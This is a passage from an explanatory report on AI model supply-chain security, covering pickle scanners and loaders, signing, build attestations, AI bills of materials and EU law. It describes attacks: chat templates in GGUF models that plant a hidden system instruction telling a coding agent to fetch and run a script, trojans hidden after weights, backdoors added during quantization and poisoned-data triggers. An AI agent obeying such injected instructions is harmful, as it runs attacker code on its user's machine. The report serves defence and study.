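Only about one warning in 72 would be correct. The true share may be higher, because Kellas and colleagues chose harmless models from libraries with unusual classes, which are more likely to set off a scanner. The security company Protect AI has scanned more than four million models for Hugging Face, and The Next Web (2026) reports that the company found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or at most 1.3%. But if only one model in a thousand is malicious, more than nine in ten of the flagged models would be harmless.

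Users who see many false warnings may learn to ignore them. For example, Hugging Face's scanner warned about suspicious functions in a model that recognises names in English text and had been downloaded more than a million times. To confirm that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to review its instructions and then read the source code of flair, the library it was made for. Few users would do this, and many wouldn't know how.

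### Loaders that permit only certain functions

A restricted loader carries out a pickle file's steps but stops if a step refers to a function outside an approved list, so it doesn't have to recognise malicious files. PyTorch's weights-only loader works this way and has been the default since version 2.6. Its list consists mostly of functions that PyTorch needs, so it also rejects some harmless models made with other libraries.

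The 37.7% in the table overstates how often this happens. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, Kellas and colleagues found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model the loader would reject. That is still enough to cause trouble, because people downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Flair's maintainers turned the restriction off so their users' models would load, and those users may not know they have lost the protection.

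PickleBall, the researchers' own loader, makes two lists for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find out what a model of a given class should contain and which functions Python needs to rebuild it. The first list covers the items that a file may refer to, and the second, much shorter, covers the functions that the file may call. For the 16 libraries in the test, the first list had 767 to 1,816 entries and the second had 61 to 64. If a file refers to something that isn't on the first list, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. A model can therefore still load when the unlisted item is, say, a leftover record of its training.

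PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models, compared with 157 for PyTorch's loader. Making the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing them added less than half a millisecond to a typical load. Of the 51 models PickleBall wrongly rejected, 44 came from two image-recognition libraries in the YOLO family. It loaded only 15 of the 51 models from one of these libraries, Ultralytics. The researchers attribute most of these failures to inconsistent names in the files, which they could probably work around. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them, so the shop couldn't yet count on using it without manual work.

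The zeros in the table don't rule out other attacks. Kellas and colleagues pointed out that an attacker might find a harmful use for functions on the approved list, though they knew of no such attack. In July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues reported new attacks against ten scanners and four model hubs. One type evaded the scanners 63% of the time and also got past PyTorch's weights-only loader. A restricted loader gives better protection than a scanner against the malicious models in the 2025 test, but it doesn't guarantee safety. A format that can't call functions is safer than either, so safetensors is preferable whenever a model is available in that format.

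### Five malicious GGUF models

GGUF, the usual format for running language models on one's own computer, also has no instructions for calling Python functions. But a GGUF file contains a chat template, and in November 2026 a scan of Hugging Face found attacks that relied on these templates.

The original report is *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), written for the Malspark security project. Before every reply, the software applies the template, a script that arranges messages for the model. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* describes the risk that the template may be able to run code on the computer if the software doesn't restrict it. Popular programs such as llama.cpp avoid this by using a limited template engine with no access to Python.

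The attacks in Düzgün's report worked within those limits. The templates only added text to the conversation, which is what templates are for, but the user never saw the added text.

An account called timdedid published three of the models. When a user's message contained a certain common phrase, the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. An ordinary chatbot couldn't have carried out that instruction, but a coding agent with permission to run commands could, even if its owner had typed only an innocent question. This is prompt injection, but the hostile text comes with the model instead of through a web page or a customer's message.

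The other two models came from an account called Mir2k and contained a Windows trojan, a program that would give the attacker control of the computer. The attacker had added it to the end of each file, after the weights. Programs that load GGUF files read only the parts the header points to, so they skipped the trojan and the models worked normally. On 26 November, the attacker changed both templates so that the models began every answer with a command for the user to run. Anyone who pasted the command into Windows would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

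The safetensors loader rejects a file with anything left over after the listed weights, so it would have blocked the hiding place. The format would not have blocked the templates, because safetensors models keep them in a separate file.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Loading the models did no harm by itself. The attack worked only if someone ran the command or gave an agent permission to run it. A test that loaded each model on an isolated machine and watched for suspicious behaviour would therefore probably have passed all five.

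Hugging Face had recorded 2,428 downloads of the five models by 27 November. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, 黃's article for the Hong Kong news site HK01, gives 2,807 by the time Hugging Face took them down on 29 November. As with the earlier attacks, these figures don't count victims, although the title of Düzgün's report uses that word. Many people who downloaded the models were never exposed to the full attack. Mir2k's models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and copies from before 26 November contained the trojan but not the command to start it.

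### What the scan can and can't show

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. The scan covered 572,184 chat templates. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF models. The rate of malicious models depends on which of these totals is the denominator.

| Five malicious models among | Total | Rate per million | One in |
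|---|---|---|---|
| All model repositories | 3,273,389 | 1.5 | 655,000 |
| Chat templates read | 572,184 | 8.7 | 114,000 |
| GGUF repositories | 226,310 | 22 | 45,000 |

The last row is the most relevant to someone choosing a GGUF model. All five of these were "uncensored" models from unknown accounts, which are riskier to download than models from their original publisher.

All three rates are lower bounds. The scan looked for suspicious templates and for extra data in GGUF files, so it couldn't detect triggers that an attacker had trained into the weights. It also didn't look for harmful pickle files or Python code. It covered a single day and missed anything that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the 13 repositories from the ARTEX campaign, removed two days earlier.

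The date of a scan also mattered for Mir2k's models. On 25 November their templates were still clean, so a scan that checked only templates would have passed them. Other accounts may now have models in the same state.

Removing a model from Hugging Face doesn't remove its copies. On 29 November, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Ollama's model library still had a file identical to one of timdedid's, which had been downloaded 173 times there. The totals in the table don't include downloads from Ollama's library.

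*Canary*, a web page with no named author or date, reports a scan that found 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models. That is about 130 per million, nearly six times the rate in the last row. The page gives too little detail to be strong evidence. Its definition of "malicious" also seems broader, since it includes templates that suppress some of a model's answers. Whether such a template is malicious may depend on whether its author told users about it.

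Templates are much easier to check than weights, since a person can read one in a few minutes. The security company Pillar Security argues that the obstacle is practical, because people don't yet treat templates as code that affects security. In January 2026 it counted more than 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face, about 88% of them in GGUF, and only around 2,600 with distinct chat templates. The shop's programmer could compare her model's template with the original publisher's and read any lines that differ. She could also tell llama.cpp to ignore the template in the file and use a copy she has already reviewed, which would still protect her if someone else later took control of the publisher's account.

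## What signatures, build records and bills of materials can verify

Comparing a chat template with the original publisher's helps only if the programmer knows that the copy she trusts came from that publisher. Signatures and similar records can show whether it did, but people often expect them to prove more than they can. A user may want to know five things about a model or package, and each needs a different method.

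| Question | Method | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the bytes I expected? | Hash | Whether the expected bytes were safe |
| Who published them? | Signature | Whether the publisher is honest and careful |
| How did the publisher build them? | Build attestation | Whether an attacker had got into the build |
| What do they contain? | Bill of materials | Whether the list is complete and true |
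| How do they behave? | Testing and monitoring | Behaviour that nobody thought to test |

Isolation means running a component where it can reach little else. This limits the damage when the answer to one of these questions turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't help answer any of them.

### Hashes and pinned versions

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, the usual method, produces 64 characters for any file, from a one-word note to a 140-gigabyte model. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, so a matching hash means that the user's file has the same bytes as the original.

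To pin the shop's packages this way, the programmer creates a lock file that lists every package, its version and its hash. The installer later recalculates each hash and rejects any file that doesn't match. PyPI warns that the output of `pip freeze`, a command that lists installed packages, is not a proper lock file because it records only names and versions. Version 26.1 of pip, Python's standard installer, can write a proper lock file. When Willison (2026) tried it in April on two packages, the file was 519 lines long because it also covered all their dependencies.

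The same version of pip can also enforce a waiting period for new releases. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, ignore this period for security updates by default, but Dependabot's warnings can arrive weeks late.

Pinning matters at least as much for models, because the name a program uses to fetch a model can later point to different files. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes a check for KServe, a system that runs models on Kubernetes. The operator would specify the expected hash, and the downloader would reject anything that didn't match. In the paper's tests, calculating the hash in a separate pass after the download added up to 53% to the delivery time, but calculating it during the download added less than 0.1%, so speed is a poor reason to skip the check. KServe's developers were still reviewing the design in July 2026.

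A hash check is only as reliable as the source of the expected value. If the programmer had copied that value from the fake Privacy Filter page, the fake files would have matched it.

### How a publisher signs a model

A signature ties the hashes to a publisher. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a standard format for models in June 2025, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. Publishers can use their own long-term keys or Sigstore, a signing service that issues temporary credentials. With Sigstore, signing goes roughly like this:

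1. The signing program calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder and puts the file names and hashes in a list.
2. It creates a temporary pair of keys: a private key for making signatures and a public key for checking them.
3. The publisher logs in, for example with a company email account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account. The certificate expires soon afterwards.
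4. The program signs the list with the private key, which nobody needs again.
5. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log.
6. The publisher uploads the signature along with the model.

The user's program recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature using the public key. The log shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid, so the check still works years later. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* adds that a company can watch the log for signatures it didn't authorise, such as those made by a rogue employee.

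Finally, the program compares the account on the certificate with the one the user expects, which the user has to supply. For example, IBM tells people who check its Granite models to require the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com. A valid signature alone shows very little, because an impersonator can sign a fake model with their own account.

The signature also protects only the files on the list. The OpenSSF format can cover weights, settings, tokenizers and datasets together, but many publishers sign only some of them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates and descriptive files outside the signature. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that this is rare on open model hubs.

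More publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF worked with Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically on upload. Signature checking has lagged behind, and Kliukovkin found that operators still have to arrange it themselves when they deploy a model. Red Hat distributes a tool that can check signatures on Kubernetes, but it covers only the programs that an administrator has marked.

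### How PyPI records where a package came from

Build attestations on PyPI depend on Trusted Publishing, which replaces long-lived upload passwords. A maintainer tells PyPI which build service, project and script may publish the package. When the script runs on GitHub, for example, GitHub gives it a short-lived token that identifies the project and script. The script exchanges this token for temporary permission to upload, and uses the same identity to get a Sigstore certificate. It then signs a statement containing the package file's hash, and PyPI checks that the signer matches the publisher the maintainer registered.

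snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* gives a real example. For version 26.0 of a package named packaging, the attestation names the GitHub project `pypa/packaging` and the script `publish.yml`. A lock file in the pylock.toml format can store these details. If a later release came from another project, or had no attestation at all, a program could flag the change, and so could a person reviewing the new lock file.

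Attestations help ordinary users most when a missing one warns that a release was uploaded directly, as in the second Ultralytics wave. LiteLLM and telnyx both adopted Trusted Publishing after they were attacked, so any future direct upload should stand out to users who check. Trusted Publishing also leaves no long-lived upload password to steal (Larson, 2026, *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*).

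PyPI accepts two kinds of attestation. A publish attestation records which trusted publisher uploaded the file. The other kind follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for secure builds. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, this attestation identifies the exact version of the source code, the build script and how the script built the package. An investigator can use it to trace a bad package to its source. Neither kind shows whether the publisher deserves trust, and PyPI's *Security model* leaves that judgment to the user.

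When PyPI introduced attestations in November 2024, just over 5% of the 360 most popular projects published them, according to Sigstore. By the end of 2025, PyPI (2025) counted more than 50,000 projects that used Trusted Publishing, and 17% of the year's uploads had an attestation. Adoption has grown quickly, but most uploads still lack an attestation, so a missing one is a warning only for projects that normally have them.

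### Valid attestations on malicious packages

An attestation can prove little once attackers control the build, as an attack in May 2026 showed. The attackers compromised 84 package files across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript tools. A worm then spread the attack to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

SLSA (2026) describes how the attackers exploited a badly configured build script, planted files in the build cache and copied the build's identity token from the machine's memory. The token let them obtain genuine Sigstore certificates, so their packages had valid attestations. The security company StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, explained that an attestation confirms which build system made a package but not whether that system was working as intended.

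Several reports said that the packages had attestations at SLSA Build Level 3. This level requires the build service to prevent builds from affecting each other and to keep signing secrets away from the project's own build steps. SLSA replied that the attestations were cryptographically valid but that the build service didn't meet those requirements. SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but its reply is supported by the fact that the attackers got the token from a place that should be inaccessible under Level 3.

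The distinction is not much help to someone installing the package, though, because the signature check succeeds either way. To tell the two cases apart, she would have to know how well the build service isolates its builds.

### Signed weights and compressed copies

A signature may also cover a different file from the one the user runs. A laboratory signs its full-precision weights, but the bicycle shop's programmer might download a quantized GGUF copy, in which another person has stored each weight with fewer bits. That person can sign the copy, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that the signature would be just as valid if they had added a backdoor during quantization.

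The programmer could check the copy by repeating the quantization and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai describe the process as a function:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the quantized file and W is the full-precision weights. The recipe θ sets how many bits each part gets, and C measures which weights matter most. M is the file's other contents, such as the tokenizer and chat template, and E is the environment, including the quantizing program's version, the compiler and the processor. In principle, anyone with the same inputs and an equivalent environment can make the same file.

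The environment matters because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. It rounds the product, 1.0201, to 1.02, so the answer is 0. But some processors can multiply and subtract in one step and round only at the end, which gives 0.0001. A compiler setting determines which method the program uses. During quantization, a difference this small can change the scale the program uses for a block of weights, which changes the bytes in the file.

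Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 had usable files. None met Liu and Tsai's standard for independent checking, because none recorded the whole environment used to make the files. This was partly inevitable, since the GGUF format has no field for the environment, but only 19 of the model pages even listed the release of llama.cpp used to make the file. The source weights and any calibration data were available for 148 repositories.

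They then tried to reproduce files from four of the repositories. The information on the model pages wasn't enough to reproduce any of the files in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format. Once they supplied the right compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part, they reproduced seven of eight target files on x86 processors and five of eight on arm64.

A different compiler setting produced identical files on every platform tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%. The low rate of verifiable models is therefore mainly due to poor record-keeping, and publishers could largely fix this by adding a few lines of text and a copy of the calibration file. Debian has already achieved something similar with ordinary software, and independent rebuilds reproduce over 96% of the packages in one of its releases.

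Someone who can't repeat the whole quantization could check blocks of weights at random. If an attacker altered m of the N blocks, the chance that k checks miss them all is about (1 − m/N)ᵏ. With 100 altered blocks among a million, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 30,000 checks. That is 3% of the file, but if the attacker altered only ten blocks, it would take about 260,000 checks.

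*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every further change to a model, such as fine-tuning or merging, requires new hashes and a new signature. A model that four people have worked on in turn may need four signatures before its user can trace it back to the original laboratory.

### What an AI bill of materials contains

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) describes a system's contents so that other programs can search them. The shop's AIBOM might include this invented entry:

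```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "shop-assistant",
  "version": "2.1",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..."}],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "base-model-7b"}]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [{"type": "dataset", "name": "repair-dialogues"}]
    },
    "considerations": {
      "technicalLimitations": ["Invents prices for discontinued parts"]
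    }
  }
}
```

If someone later finds malicious text in the repair-dialogues dataset, the shop can search for the dataset's name and learn immediately that its chatbot is affected. Without the entry, the shop might have to ask whoever fine-tuned the model, and that person may no longer be reachable.

The entry follows CycloneDX, a format OWASP first developed for security work. The main alternative, the Linux Foundation's SPDX, started as a way to record software licences and later added descriptions of AI models and datasets. Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing software containers, supports both formats. A signature on an AIBOM shows who made the claims in it, but the claims can still be wrong.

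Nguyen and colleagues want every project's AIBOM to describe the model's architecture and known weaknesses. It would also record the data's origin, processing and possible quality problems, along with any steps taken to address them. Finally, it would list external services and packages, with their known vulnerabilities.

Most of these fields would have helped with problems in the paper's sample, such as the dataset full of malicious web addresses. The case for listing known vulnerabilities is less convincing, because the list can go out of date the next day. It would be safer to record exact package versions and have a program look up their vulnerabilities when somebody needs them.

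Publishers may well also lack the information to fill in an AIBOM accurately. In the study of 52 model repositories described earlier, at least 19 had no list of the packages they needed, which is one of the easiest parts to write. The build details missing from Liu and Tsai's 198 repositories suggest the same problem. A tool could turn a model's page into a tidy AIBOM in seconds, but any information missing from the page would also be missing from the AIBOM.

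### Why a signature can't reveal a hidden trigger

Suppose a laboratory unknowingly trains a model on the 250 poisoned documents from the experiment by Souly and colleagues. The backdoor is then in the weights before anyone calculates a hash. The laboratory signs the model, and its build attestation correctly names the training system. Every check succeeds, but the model still writes gibberish when somebody enters the trigger phrase. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's cybersecurity and intelligence agency, likewise notes that hashes and signatures can't detect changes made to data before its publication.

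Liu and Tsai also tested whether statistics could detect tampering. This is an easier problem because the checker has a clean original and only needs to decide whether the differences are just rounding errors. Their method detected random changes to the stored weights once the changes affected more than a threshold share, which was up to about 0.2% in their main tests, or 14 million weights in a model with seven billion. It completely missed a small, targeted change to the embeddings, which convert tokens into numbers. They therefore recommend reproducing the file exactly instead of judging how suspicious the differences look.

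A trigger learned in training is harder to find because the checker may have no clean version of the model for comparison. Reproducing a quantized file exactly doesn't reveal the trigger either, since an accurate copy of a poisoned model is also poisoned.

The Australian guidance also suggests comparing models trained on different data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, or pruning and fine-tuning it before use. Comparison and monitoring will reveal a trigger only if it appears in a test or in real use. Fine-tuning is unreliable too, as the experiments by Hu and colleagues showed, and the guidance warns that pruning and similar changes often reduce performance. These measures may be worthwhile for an important system, but a team that has taken them all should still assume that its model could have a trigger.

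### Isolation

To prepare for failures it can't detect, the shop can limit what each component can reach. It could run the model server under an account without administrator rights, keep passwords off that machine and block outgoing connections except to the order system. The LiteLLM malware would then have found few secrets to steal and had trouble sending them anywhere.

Some developers in the discussions that Nguyen and colleagues read had proposed such measures, including a sandbox for the AI framework Haystack, but the researchers found that complexity had limited the use of sandboxing. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends that organisations store and test datasets on separate machines before bringing them into their own systems.

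Isolation can't remove access that a component needs for its work, such as a chatbot's access to the refund system. It also has little effect on harmful text.

### Six attacks and five safeguards

The table shows how far each safeguard helps against six kinds of attack or weakness, assuming the user carries out the checks.

| Problem | Hash and pinned version | Signature | Build attestation | AIBOM | Isolation |
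|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked build | **Partly.** Users stay on the earlier, safe release, but new users may pin the bad one | **No.** The project's own system signs the malware | **Rarely.** The record names the usual build system | **Afterwards.** It helps find affected systems | **Partly.** Malware can reach fewer secrets |
| Stolen publishing key | **Partly.** It protects existing users, as with a hijacked build | **Sometimes.** It fails if the stolen key can also sign | **Yes,** if the project normally has attestations, because a direct upload lacks one | **Afterwards.** It identifies systems with the bad version | **Partly.** It limits the malware in the same way |
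| Impersonated model | **No,** if the expected hash comes from the fake page | **Yes,** if the user requires the real publisher's identity | **Yes,** on the same condition, but few models have one | **No.** The impersonator can copy or invent it | **Partly.** A malicious script can do less damage |
| Malicious chat template | **Partly.** It blocks later changes, but not a template that was bad from the start | **Partly.** It must cover the template, and the publisher must be honest | **Partly.** It can show which source the template came from, but not whether it is safe | **Little.** It can list the template but not judge it | **Partly.** It can block commands but not misleading answers |
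| Outdated dependency | **No.** Pinning keeps the old version in place | **No.** An old file still has a valid signature | **No.** The original build was genuine | **Yes.** A program can compare the list with advisories | **Partly.** It can make the flaw harder to reach |
| Poisoned training data | **No.** The hash includes the trigger's effect on the weights | **No.** An honest publisher may sign a poisoned model | **Little.** It may name the dataset but can't show that the data are clean | **Afterwards.** It can identify models trained on a bad dataset | **Partly.** It limits actions but not harmful text |

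Isolation is the only safeguard that helps in every row, but it never gives full protection. The AIBOM is most useful after somebody else has discovered a problem, so its value depends on how quickly its users learn of the discovery.

The best combination depends on what the shop is installing. For Python packages, a lock file with hashes and publisher details would take little effort and would block or expose several of these attacks. For a quantized model from an unknown account, the signatures, build records and bill of materials could all be in order, and the shop would still be trusting someone it doesn't know. It would do better to get the original weights from a publisher it can identify and quantize them itself.

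### What guidance and law require

The Australian Signals Directorate updated its guidance in March 2026 and published it with agencies from seven other countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The agencies advise organisations to require and maintain an AIBOM and a software bill of materials, or equivalent documents, for the AI systems they use, and to keep a registry of the exact model versions they have tested and approved. Each organisation decides which measures to put first.

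The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, is binding and covers most software and connected devices that businesses supply in the EU. Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a national response team and ENISA an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also send them a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The Act as adopted applies these duties from 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements from 11 December 2027.

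The later requirements include a machine-readable software bill of materials that covers at least a product's direct dependencies. The manufacturer doesn't have to make it public. The Act doesn't require information about training data or a model's known weaknesses, so a manufacturer could comply without providing most of what Nguyen and colleagues want in an AIBOM.

The Act treats open-source projects differently according to who runs them and why. Volunteers who publish software without making money from it are generally outside its scope, as are people who contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for. A foundation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use may count as a "steward". Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development. The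 authorities can't fine them for breaking these rules.

A company that builds a volunteer's package into its product must exercise due diligence over that package. If it finds a flaw in the package, it must tell the maintainers and, where appropriate, share any fix it writes. The bicycle shop probably isn't a manufacturer under the Act if it only runs a chatbot on its own website, but a company that sold it the chatbot software might be.

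### Whether the paperwork burdens volunteers

Many maintainers already struggle to read the security reports they receive. They could reasonably object that signatures, attestations and AIBOMs add unpaid work that mostly benefits companies using their software for free. A legal exemption might not help much, since those companies can still send volunteers many questionnaires.

Some of these records take maintainers much more work to produce than others. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) says that projects already using Trusted Publishing probably don't need to change anything to produce attestations, and Sigstore uses temporary keys, so maintainers have none to look after. Bills of materials for packages are also becoming easier to produce. Larson reports that hundreds of Python projects now support a standard for putting one inside a package. These projects include auditwheel and Maturin,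 tools that prepare packages for publication, so some maintainers may get a bill of materials without writing it themselves.

The objection is much stronger against the descriptive fields that Nguyen and colleagues want to make mandatory for every project. They hope automated tools can collect this information from public platforms, but a tool can't extract a data-quality problem nobody has written down. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home may not know what went into the base model, and a mandatory field would encourage them to guess. Companies that sell AI products are better able to investigate, so it would be fairer to require the detailed account from them.
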